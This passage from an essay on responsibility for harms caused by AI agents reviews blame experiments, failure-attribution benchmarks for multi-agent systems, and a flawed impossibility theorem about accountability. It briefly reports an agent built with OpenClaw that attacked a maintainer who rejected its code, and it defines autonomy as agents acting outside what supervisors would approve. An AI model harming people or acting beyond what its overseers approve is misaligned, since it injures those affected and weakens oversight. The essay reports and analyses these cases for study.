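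In the care model, these presumptions raise the share of harms for which a company has to pay. If they raised it from half to 70%, the test would save the company $105,000, and the company would run it without any multiplier. The presumptions would not change the decision of a company with only $5 million. The AI Act will add to the evidence by requiring that logs from high-risk systems be kept for at least six months, but the EU has postponed the main high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028. Bauer points out that there is no official measure of how likely a victim is to prove an AI error, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

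## Testing the models on people and on AI agents

Psychologists test a formula for responsibility by checking whether it predicts how people assign blame, while engineers test a method by checking whether it finds the step that made a system fail. Doing well on one test is weak evidence of doing well on the other. For example, a formula that reproduced a common prejudice would predict people's judgements well but identify the wrong step as the cause of a failure.

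### Judging teammates and voters

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicts that people will assign less responsibility as an act gets further from being decisive. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) tested this in *Spreading the Blame* with a game in which each participant and three computer players counted the triangles in a complicated diagram. Three groups played under different rules for combining the four answers into a team result. After each round, participants assigned responsibility to every player. Their judgments depended on the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted them better than rival models did.

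Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado later ran three experiments on teams with uneven structures, reported in *Finding Fault* (2012), and found that people's blame also depended on how many ways a member could have become decisive. Chockler and Halpern's formula considers only the fewest changes needed to make a member decisive. Suppose a team wins if its captain and at least one of two teammates succeed, but all three fail. The formula gives each of them a degree of 1/2, because each would have been decisive if one other person had succeeded. But the captain had two ways of becoming decisive, since either teammate's success would have been enough, while each teammate would have needed the captain to succeed.

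When people assign responsibility, they also consider how important a person seemed to the outcome before anyone acted. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, call this criticality and combine it with how close the person came to being decisive. They varied the two separately in a new experiment, and the results supported the combined model better than one based on decisiveness alone. In the approval example, each employee under the two-approval rule is indispensable to the deletion beforehand and decisive afterwards. Both factors therefore predict that people will hold her more responsible than under the one-approval rule.

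Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Responsibility Judgments in Voting Scenarios*, constructed 170 situations that differed in committee size, the members' parties, the votes required and the votes cast. Participants held voters more responsible the closer their own vote came to being decisive, as the degree-of-responsibility formula predicts. They also held voters more responsible for surprising votes, such as a vote against their own party. The formula has no term for surprise, but a Shapley share accounts for it if the modeller uses each voter's usual behaviour as the baseline.

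Surprise can also reduce responsibility. In *Lucky or Clever?* (2018), Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues proposed that observers first use an act to update their opinion of the person. A player who wins with a brilliant, unexpected move earns extra credit because the move suggests skill, while one who wins with an unexpected and foolish gamble earns less because it suggests she will do badly next time. Their model combines this change of opinion with how close the act came to being decisive, and its predictions closely matched people's judgements in three experiments.

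These results support the idea that the structural formulas capture part of how people judge responsibility. The formulas match people's judgements best in games with explicit rules and interchangeable players.

### Judging people and machines together

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked participants about hypothetical accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver controlled the car and a secondary driver could override the primary driver. Either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

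Structural formulas do not predict this asymmetry. If the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to intervene, a correct act by either would have prevented the death. Both therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1, whether they are human or machine. Awad and colleagues warn that the asymmetry may lead juries to react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and suggest that legislators may need to set the safety standards instead.

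Tsirtsis, Gomez Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) studied longer collaborations in *Towards a Computational Model of Responsibility Judgments in Sequential Human-AI Collaboration*. They simulated simplified cases of semi-automated driving, in which a human and an AI system take a sequence of actions that depend on each other. Their model predicts responsibility from how unexpected an agent's action was and what would have happened if it had acted differently. Both affected participants' judgements, but so did how much each agent had actually contributed to the outcome, which the model left out. Who did most of the driving apparently matters to observers even when it does not change any counterfactual.

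A different measure starts from information. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*, measure how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the human alone:

human responsibility = H(outcome | automation) / H(outcome)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when an observer knows everything the automation did. Suppose an AI system recommends approving half of all deletion requests and refusing the other half, and one employee makes the final decision. If she always follows the recommendation, knowing the recommendation leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so her responsibility is 0. If she overrides one in ten recommendations to approve and one in ten to refuse, her responsibility is about 0.47. These values are averages over many decisions,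 so they do not determine who was responsible for a particular deletion.

Douer and Meyer compared the measure with behaviour in *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021). In two laboratory experiments, participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The predicted values correlated strongly with the responsibility participants actually took and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was that participants who were poor at the task intervened too often when they had a very good system, so they took more responsibility than was optimal.

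This is useful evidence that a nominal human reviewer may contribute very little. But the measure does not distinguish judgement from random choice. If the employee ignored the recommendations and tossed a coin for every request, her responsibility would be 1. A company that wanted to show meaningful human oversight would need to know whether she made better decisions when she departed from the recommendations.

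### What a misfit refutes

If people blame a car less than its driver for equally decisive mistakes, then they don't judge by decisiveness alone. It doesn't follow that the car's manufacturer ought to pay less. Chockler and Halpern's formula could be a good standard that people fail to apply, just as the rules of probability are correct even though people often misjudge probabilities.

Moral standards depend partly on people's judgements. Rosenberg and Glymour's objection that Halpern's 2015 definition clears the obedient murderer relies on a judgement that he shares the guilt. Philosophers give such judgements more weight when they survive reflection and less when they change with irrelevant details. Researchers cannot easily distinguish these two kinds of judgement from a survey of first reactions to a short story. A mismatch between a model and people's judgements matters more immediately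 to a company that wants to predict a jury's verdict, or to a legislature deciding whether to leave a question to juries.

### Naming the agent and the step

When a group of AI agents fails at a task, a developer needs to know what to fix, and people's intuitions about blame don't help much. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, the first benchmark for this problem. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Each log is labeled with one responsible agent and one decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

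This is counterfactual dependence with a tie-breaker. In the approval example, if asking to delete the records was a mistake, the agent's request is the decisive error under both approval rules. If it wasn't, there is no decisive error under the one-approval rule. Under the two-approval rule, both employees' approvals are candidates, and the definition selects the earlier one.

The annotators read each log, judged what a correction would have achieved, and discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. They did not rerun the systems, so the labels are expert opinions about what would have happened, even though the definition sounds as if it describes an experiment.

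In the original evaluation, the best overall method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. By late 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. Its method draws a graph of how later steps use earlier ones, then traces suspicious events forwards and backwards. In one log, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, a second agent overlooks a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gives the wrong count. The graph links the three steps, which helps the method identify step 16 as the source of the error, rather than step 19, where the wrong answer appears.

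Stronger language models alone did not produce this improvement. When Deng and colleagues gave a 2026 model the whole log and asked it for the answer, it named the exact step in 14.7% to 17.9% of logs. But it came within three steps in 61% to 73% of logs, about as often as their own method. Much of the progress therefore comes from choosing better among neighbouring steps. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report beating the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 percentage points on the benchmark's hand-built systems. That subset has only 58 logs, so the gain is two more correct answers.

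A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, makes the labels more reliable by creating the failures deliberately. It takes a successful run, replays its beginning exactly, and then inserts one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the 12,326 cases in which that error turned success into failure. On a sample of 300, Deng and colleagues' method identifies the right step 80.3% of the time, compared with about 70% for simply asking a model.

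Inserted errors may be much easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in this benchmark that could give away the answer. It also found that a simple classifier reading one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall on another benchmark with both kinds of error, but only because its better results on inserted errors offset its worse results on natural ones.

### When the last step is usually the answer

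A method can also score well without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a rule that always names the last step. On several sets of failures by customer-service agents, the rule was right 67% to 96% of the time. These agents mostly failed by giving up, and by convention the labels marked the point where they gave up. On Who&When's hand-built systems, the rule was right only 12% of the time, but this was still higher than the 8.8% reported for those systems in the benchmark's original evaluation.

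Naagarajan and Streif then looked for failures with a really decisive step, after which the task could no longer succeed. At each point, they applied the correct remaining actions to a copy of the database and checked whether it could still reach the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. For the same agent, the share was 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on retail tasks.

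This definition of "decisive" is stricter than the one in Who&When. If an agent gives up while the task is still achievable, correcting that last step may well rescue the task. The step can therefore count as a decisive error under Who&When's definition even though it did not make failure unavoidable. A benchmark's accuracy figures mean little to users who don't know which definition its labels follow.

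### Several defensible answers

Experts who work independently often don't agree on a single cause of a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) collected 289 logs of failures and had three experienced AI engineers mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three engineers marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

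Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. In and colleagues give an example in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code. Only the first analyst considers that attempt a mistake. A causal model can't settle this, because "correcting" a step depends on already having a view of what the agent should have done instead.

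In and colleagues therefore rank steps by how many engineers marked them, and score a language model by how well its ranking matches. They ran each model three times on every log and combined its answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.44 on hand-built systems and 0.79 on automatically designed ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated models by accepting only one answer.

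That conclusion is plausible, but the engineers could also disagree because one of them marks every small slip. That engineer would mark many steps that nobody else does, without having a different theory of the failure. Agreement doesn't prove the engineers right either, because all three can share a mistaken belief about what would have happened, and a ranking based on their votes would reproduce it.

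The disagreement is a reason for a company not to rely on one person's reading of a log when deciding which supplier's agent caused a loss. More than one step can be decisive. A rule that selects the earliest gives a definite answer, but the rule is only a convention, and it favours whichever supplier's agent acted later.

### Restarting the agent from the suspected step

The most direct way to test a counterfactual claim about an AI agent is to run the counterfactual. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that attributing a failure to something in an agent's history should involve restoring the agent to that point, changing only that thing, and letting it continue. They point out that a reader of a finished log can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. *VERSE* (2026) reached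 a similar conclusion from its own replays of coding agents, in which reading a log identified the kind of failure far more reliably than it identified the step.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a coding agent that repairs software. They restarted the agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and recorded how often it succeeded. They made 15,576 restarts, about 331 per failed run. A step's share of responsibility is the drop in the chance of success across that step, divided by the chance at the start.

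Suppose an agent starts with a 60% chance of success. Step 6 reduces it to 20%, and step 30 reduces it to 0. Step 6 then has a share of 2/3, and step 30 has a share of 1/3. The shares always add up to 1 for a failed run, though a step that improves the agent's chance of success gets a negative share. Except for dividing by the starting chance, this is Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility.

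Four OpenAI models then read the failed runs and named the first mistake. At 66% of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success did not drop. They named the step with the largest drop in only seven of their 188 answers. The two newest models also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A human annotator reported one in only one of those ten runs. But when the researchers checked ten steps that the annotator had labeled, five showed no drop either.

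The models tended to pick the point where a wrong idea became visible, such as an edit to the code. The largest drop in success rate usually came earlier, while the agent was still reading files. In one run, a file search at step 6 didn't look like an error, but it sent the agent towards the wrong part of the program, and the success rate fell from 9 in 32 restarts to none.

Acting on the measurements also worked better than acting on the labels. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting the agent where its prospects had fallen below those of a fresh start would raise its success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the point a model had labeled would lower it slightly. When they tried the first policy in 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% when it was left to continue. The experiment on a second, weaker agent gave similar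 results for the labels, with no drop in the agent's prospects at 63% of them.

Some of these figures overstate how badly the models failed. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so there was often no clear answer to find. In simulations, the researchers' own procedure picked out the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. The missing drops are harder to attribute to the limits of the test. Sixteen restarts on each side of a step can miss a small drop, but only four of the 95 distinct steps tested showed a drop of 20 percentage points or more.

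The measure also understates habitual mistakes that a developer would want to fix, because it compares each step with what the agent would usually have done. If the agent makes the same mistake in nine runs out of ten, its chance of success is already low before the mistake, and the mistake lowers it only slightly.

### Replacing the suspected step

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids that blind spot by replacing the suspected action instead of letting the agent choose again. The agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and handling recalls. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the shop to the moment before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue from there five times. As a placebo, they also have the agent repeat its original action and continue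 five times. The model's score is the difference between the two success rates.

The placebo is important because agents sometimes recover by luck. When the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, a useless diagnosis would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures. The best, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra agreed most with the other models but came eighth at repairing failures.

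The models disagreed most about a failure that shows why one log can support several answers. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete.

| Step replaced | Replacement | Models proposing it | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 | 1 to 3 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
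| 42 | Change a refund | 1 | 0 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |
| 43 | Rewrite the email | 9 | 4 or 5 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |

Rewriting the email at step 43 nearly always worked. Looking up the right order at step 34 worked in three out of five runs. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that an earlier change could also have saved the task. Who&When's definition would select step 34 if the agent made a mistake there, but most of the models chose step 43. The change proposed for step 42 made the outcome worse, although it was only one step before the most successful repair.

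Replacing an action can rescue a run even if the agent had done nothing wrong at that point, just as a passer-by can prevent an accident that somebody else is about to cause. Canale and Soulis accept that their score rewards effective interventions, which may not address the original cause. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Some of these may have needed two corrections, which a test of single replacements would miss, just as it would miss both employees under the one-approval rule.

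### Whether the rerun matches the original

All these tests assume that the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this with a scripted agent in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one several times and compared what happened next. The restored copies of each state always behaved the same way, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

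The saved states had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the restored tools failed at different moments than in the original run. Saving that position removed every difference. An investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have thought the reruns were faithful. In this experiment the final results were the same anyway because the script retried failed tools, but a language model might change its plan when a tool fails.

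Shen and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by repeating every recorded command and discarding any run whose outputs or files did not match. They could reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried. Canale and Soulis require every observation to match exactly, which is easier in a simulated shop with no randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say Shah's replay tool comes closest to the practice they want, but note that Shah, too, reports no measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs.

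Exact replay may be impossible when an agent uses a model hosted by another company, since the same input can produce different outputs. Investigators can then only compare success rates over many reruns. These comparisons can show that a step made failure more likely, but not that the original run would have succeeded without it.

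## How to judge a formal model

Experiments can test a model's predictions, but many models of responsibility predict little and owe their authority mainly to their mathematics. Readers can check much of that mathematics with small examples. Six questions catch many of the common problems:

- Does anything follow once a neutral letter replaces the word "responsibility"? Naumov and Tao's theorems pass this check. Even if "responsible" became "X", they would still show which yes-or-no procedures always pass through someone who can force either result.
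- Can the axioms hold together in ordinary cases? The axioms behind the Shapley value always can, because the Shapley value satisfies all of them.
- Does every step of the proof follow? The following-distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety looked sound until Koopman and colleagues tried a rear car with better brakes.
- Can anyone measure the inputs? Anyone can count how many votes had to change in an election. Nobody can measure the constant N, which sets how far cost excuses an agent in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula.
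- Could any observation count against the model? Bauer names several. If he is right about English penalty clauses, courts should enforce sums above actual losses almost always for some kinds of clause and almost never for others, with few kinds in between.
- Do the simulations test the theory, or only recompute its formula? Azevedo's simulated agents obey the same assumptions as his formulas, so they could hardly have contradicted him. By contrast, rerunning a failure from Who&When could show that its label is wrong.

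A model that only proposes a definition can be useful without predicting anything, but a claim to have proved something about AI systems has to meet a higher standard.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim in *The Accountability Horizon* to have proved that there is no legitimate way to assign responsibility to individuals once AI agents are autonomous enough and work in a feedback loop with people. They compare this to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, though they acknowledge that their result depends on a more specific model. If they were right, a company could calculate in advance whether anyone could legitimately be held responsible for what its agents do.

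A feedback loop exists when an agent influences a person whose response influences the agent, directly or through others. One of the paper's examples is a three-member loop in which a diagnostic system informs a treatment system, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic system.

Tibebu and Shemtaga give each party a share of responsibility for each type of outcome, and require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

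- Attributability: a party with a share above 0 must have had some causal effect on the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: a party's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome given its own act and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share must reach a minimum that the modeller sets.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let a be the lowest such product among the AI agents in a loop, and let n be the number of people and AI agents in the smallest loop that contains both. According to the theorem, no shares can satisfy all four axioms if

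a > 1 − 1/n

This threshold, the "Accountability Horizon", is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.667 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. The proof has four steps:

1. Every loop produces some type of outcome that only its members affect. By attributability, everyone else has a share of 0.
2. A lemma states that no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − a, because the outcome depends on AI agents whose acts the member cannot fully predict.
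3. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share exceeds 1 − a, so the shares add up to at most n × (1 − a).
4. If a is above 1 − 1/n, this maximum is below 1, which contradicts completeness.

The paper illustrates this with an imaginary trading firm that has ten human staff, eight AI agents and a smallest loop of three. The lowest autonomy in the loop is 0.621, so the shares could add up to as much as 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, and the theorem does not apply. If the lowest autonomy rises to 0.70, their maximum total falls to 0.90, and a tenth of the responsibility cannot go to anyone.

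### What remains without the word "responsibility"

If the shares of responsibility are renamed x, the last two steps show that n numbers, each below 1/n, cannot add up to 1. This is true whatever the numbers measure, so only the lemma about foresight makes the result about AI.

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that transparency and audits cannot restore accountability "at a fixed autonomy level". But by their measure, an agent becomes less autonomous when its supervisor learns more about its beliefs. In their proof, they accept that transparency tools could bring a system back below the threshold, but they count this as a reduction in autonomy. A manager who read only the conclusion would wrongly think that transparency is useless.

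*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument without a theorem. It draws on 15 earlier papers and 27 expert interviews to describe conditions under which nobody can achieve accountability "regardless of effort", as long as the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays the same. Most efforts to improve accountability change that arrangement. In the paper's main example, an agent built with the open-source system OpenClaw attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and nobody could identify the agent's operator. Requiring operators to be registered would address that problem directly. The paper's 20-question checklist, which detected 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, is therefore more useful as a list of problems to fix than as evidence that nothing would help.

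### Axioms that clash without any AI

Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The stranger dies. The man foresaw this with probability 1/6, so the foreseeability bound limits his share to 1/6. Nobody else did anything, so completeness requires his share to be 1. The axioms therefore rule out any legitimate way to hold him responsible, even though the case involves no AI agent or feedback loop.

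The approval example has the same problem. Suppose the agent, like each employee, thought there was a 20% chance that someone needed the records. None of the three could have foreseen the harm with a probability above 20%, so their shares add up to at most 0.6 under either rule. The Shapley value does divide the whole harm, but under the one-approval rule it gives the agent 2/3, far above the limit of 0.2.

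There is no feedback loop here either, because the agent sends its request, the employees decide, and nothing goes back to the agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe one-way systems like this as "always governable", however autonomous the agents are. They infer this partly from their impossibility theorem not applying to such systems, but a system can fall outside the theorem and still be ungovernable.

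They also offer a positive argument, which divides responsibility in proportion to foresight. In the approval example, if all three parties foresaw the harm equally, each gets 1/3, which again exceeds the limit of 0.2. The method works only if the parties' probabilities add up to at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive this condition from the NESS test, the legal test that Beckers also builds on. But the test concerns what caused an outcome and implies nothing about how well anyone foresaw it. The claim that legitimate shares always exist below the threshold is therefore no better supported than the claim that none exist above it.

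Better forecasting would not remove the clash. Suppose a doctor and an AI adviser distinguish three outcomes for a patient: recovery, disability and death. Each party's probabilities for the three outcomes add up to 1 however much it knows, so the total for both parties is 2. Completeness requires the two parties' probabilities for each outcome to add up to at least 1, which means at least 3 across all the outcomes. At least one outcome must therefore fall short of 1. The same is true whenever there are more types of outcome than parties, so a modeller can create an impossibility just by describing the outcomes in more detail.

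Tibebu and Shemtaga also assume that a party can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it can affect that outcome, which excludes most real situations. They call this "faithfulness" and describe it as standard in causal inference, but the word usually means there that variables are statistically independent only when the structure of the causal model requires it. Their version fails for any bystander who sees an accident coming and cannot affect it. It also limits the theorem to outcomes that everyone outside the loop considers impossible.

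### From low information to low probability

The foresight lemma uses mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its proof goes from the claim that what a member of the loop knows can remove at most a fraction 1 − a of the uncertainty about the outcome to the conclusion that the member's probability for the outcome is at most 1 − a.

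That step does not follow. Suppose an outcome occurs in 90% of runs, and one member has no special information about the current run. The member's knowledge removes none of the uncertainty, so by the lemma's reasoning the probability should be 0, but the outcome is still 90% likely from the member's point of view.

The paper's own appendix contains a more accurate formula:

foresight ≤ base rate + √(information / 2)

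The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in general. With no information, this formula gives a limit of 90% in the example. The appendix then moves from this limit to the one in the lemma without explaining what happened to the base rate.

The error leaves the proof incomplete and also makes the theorem false. A counterexample is a small simulated market in which only one person and two AI agents trade. The first agent reacts only to the person, the second agent only to the first, and the person only to the second, so the smallest loop has three members. The only outcomes considered are the price ending the day higher or lower. Each is about 50% likely, and each trader can shift the odds slightly. Giving each trader a share of 1/3 satisfies all four axioms for both outcomes, as long as the minimum share is no higher than 1/3. This holds even if the AI agents have an autonomy of 0.95,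 far above the threshold of 0.667.

A second gap is that the paper defines the independence of an agent's beliefs relative to its human supervisor, but the lemma uses this number to limit what every member of the loop can know about the agent. Two copies of the same AI model might predict each other very well even if the supervisor could predict neither.

Another lemma, which the main proof does not need, introduces an "interaction residual" that can take an impossible value. The residual is supposed to be the part of an outcome's probability that the members' separate effects don't explain, so it can't exceed 1. But if each of three members passes on 90% of the influence it receives, the product of the three rates is 0.729, and the paper's formula gives a residual of 0.729 / (1 − 0.729), or about 2.7. Tibebu and Shemtaga rely on this residual when they argue that their result would still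 hold under a different version of the foreseeability bound.

### Measuring autonomy and testing the theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga say that software can compute the size of the smallest loop exactly from a map of who influences whom, but the map depends on the period the modeller considers. In the approval example, a single request creates no loop. A week of requests does create one if the agent reads the refusals and changes what it asks for next time. That loop could be as small as one employee and the agent, which would lower the threshold to 0.5.

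Autonomy is harder to measure. In the paper, an act counts as approved if the supervisor would choose it more than half as often as a random pick from all the available acts would. The result therefore depends on the number of available acts, and an agent that can type any command has more than anyone can list. The other component requires comparing the agent's beliefs with the supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga sensibly suggest approximating this by comparing what the two predict about the same events, but they have not done so for any deployed system.

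By the paper's estimate, an error in each component could cause an error twice as large in their product. The imaginary trading firm is only 0.046 below the threshold, so an error of 0.03 in each component would make it impossible to tell which side of the threshold the firm is on.

A court's decision could not count against the theorem. If a judge held one company fully responsible for what a highly autonomous system did, Tibebu and Shemtaga could reply that the judgment broke one of their axioms and was therefore not legitimate. This is normal for a theorem about ideal standards, but it means that court cases can't confirm the theorem either.

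The lemma makes a testable prediction. Researchers could measure the autonomy of the agents in a loop, ask every member to forecast the outcome, and check whether anyone's probability exceeds 1 − a. In a loop of highly autonomous agents that nearly always finish their task, a forecaster who knew only their success rate would give a probability above 1 − a.

The paper's simulations do not run this test. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random groups of five people and five AI agents, drew each agent's autonomy at random, and calculated the "deficit", the part of responsibility that nobody can take:

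deficit = 1 − n × (1 − a)

The simulation showed no deficit in any group below the threshold and a deficit in every group with a mixed loop above it, but these results were guaranteed because the formula is positive exactly when a is above 1 − 1/n. The simulated agents made no forecasts, and the program did not search for shares that satisfy the axioms.

A second experiment varied the weights in a summary measure of autonomy. The verdicts stayed the same in 100% of cases because the threshold formula does not contain those weights. In a third experiment, which varied the minimum share, the proportion of groups over the threshold rose from 6.9% to 27.2%. That rise followed from another formula in the paper. Tibebu and Shemtaga state that the experiments check only "internal consistency" and are not evidence about real systems. In the abstract, they write less carefully that the experiments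 "confirm all theoretical predictions".

### What a repaired theorem would need

A repair would have to start with the foreseeability bound, which causes the problem in the revolver case. One option is to require only that a party foresaw, or should have foreseen, a risk above some minimum, such as 5%. The party's share of responsibility could then be any size. The man with the revolver would be fully responsible, and the parties in the approval example could be too.

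This change would also remove the contradiction in the proof, because low foresight would no longer limit the total. One would instead have to prove that in some loops nobody foresees even the minimum risk. With the appendix's formula, this is possible for rare outcomes. If a harm occurs in one run in 1,000 and the information term is 0.0002, foresight is at most 0.001 + √0.0001 = 0.011, so nobody reaches the 5% minimum.

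Such a proof would need to establish a limit on what a member knows in the particular case, because mutual information is an average. A smoke alarm that is silent nearly every day gives little information on average, but someone who hears it can foresee a fire. The proof would also need to show that autonomy or feedback makes the harm hard to foresee. In the numerical example, the harm is hard to foresee mostly because it is rare, and rare accidents also happen in factories without AI agents.

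A theorem repaired in this way would quantify Matthias's claim that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do. It would also be open to the main objection to his argument, which is that knowing how often a kind of harm occurs may be enough to make someone responsible for it.

No correction or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Blanchette, who reports reaching the result independently, treats it as a "proven impossibility" and applies it to legal proceedings about criminal risk assessment, discrimination by algorithms and medical decisions. The theorem covers these cases only if they meet its conditions, which include a feedback loop and a high level of autonomy. A judge who reads a defendant's risk score once, for example, is not in a feedback loop with the software. The theorem therefore does not explain why courts may well struggle to establish causes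 in such cases.

### A total that cannot fail to add up

Hu and colleagues, whose proposal for detailed agent records includes a way to turn them into shares, call the result "computable responsibility". They start from each party's causal contribution:

contribution = P(harm in the actual run) − P(harm if the party's decisions were removed or neutralised)

The shares must then meet three conditions. A party's share is proportional to its contribution if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and is 0 otherwise. Any party with a real and foreseeable contribution has a share above 0. The shares and a residual for institutions such as regulators and standards bodies add up to 1.

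The last condition resembles Tibebu and Shemtaga's completeness axiom, but it can never conflict with anything, because Hu and colleagues define the residual as whatever remains after the other shares. The condition would hold even if a modeller chose the other shares badly.

The residual also leaves the size of the shares undetermined. Suppose the agent's developer answers for the agent, and all three parties could have foreseen the harm. Under the two-approval rule, removing any party's decision would have prevented the harm, so each has a contribution of 1. Their shares must be equal, but they could be 1/3 each with nothing left for institutions, or 1% each with 97% left for institutions. Both choices meet all three conditions. For a $90,000 loss, the first employee would owe $30,000 in the first case and $900 in the second.

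Under the one-approval rule, the function gives the same result as the but-for test. Each employee's contribution is 0, and the developer's share could be anything above 0.

The residual may not be anyone's responsibility either. Hu and colleagues hold institutions responsible for it only if they had the authority and capacity to close the gap and failed. If no institution meets these conditions, no one is responsible for that part of the total, and a responsibility gap remains even though the sum is still 1.

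The inputs are also hard to obtain. Hu and colleagues describe the contribution as "a theoretical anchor rather than a directly observed quantity". They also divide each party's responsibility along dimensions such as law, ethics and professional practice. People have to judge the value for each dimension, and those who govern each field choose the weights for combining the values. A computer can do only the final weighted average without further guidance. Their experiments predicted which runs would fail and did not calculate anyone's share of responsibility.

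The modeller could fix this by assessing institutions in the same way as everyone else. They would estimate how much more likely the harm became because a regulator did not act, then divide the total among all the parties, including the regulator, in proportion to their contributions. Each share would have a definite size, and evidence about the regulator could show that its share was wrong. If every contribution was 0, the modeller would still need another measure, such as the Shapley value.

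### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Software can now check proofs like these line by line. The proof checker Lean would have rejected the lemma about foresight, because no valid argument leads from low information to low probability. But if someone had entered the lemma as an assumption, Lean would have accepted the rest of the proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) warns that Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking, examines only proofs, so a valid proof may establish something other than the intended claim. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) finds that most defects in tests of AI theorem provers arise when someone translates an informal problem into a formal statement.

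A dispute in November 2026 helps to separate the issues. L. Alpöge had released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The proof was 175,187 machine-written files with no explanatory paper. A critic, Nielsen, noticed that one condition, which was supposed to express a geometric fact, was defined as true, and concluded that the whole proof was empty.

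Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the archive in 52 hours and confirmed the observation but not the conclusion. A trivial intermediate step does not invalidate a proof if the checker works and accepts the complete derivation. Schiller also confirmed that the final statement is the standard version of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and that the proof depends only on three standard axioms.

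Schiller distinguishes three questions: whether a statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software is sound, and whether the formal statement means what people say it means. The third was easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians agree on how to state it. There is no agreed formal statement of what responsibility is, so a theorem about responsibility can follow from its axioms and be checked by sound software without resolving most of the disagreement.

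According to Lean's axiom check, Bauer's 17 theorems about penalty clauses depend on no axioms, not even the three standard ones, but this check covers only mathematical principles. Bauer's model also assumes that courts will treat working human oversight as a legitimate interest, and only a court can show whether that is right.

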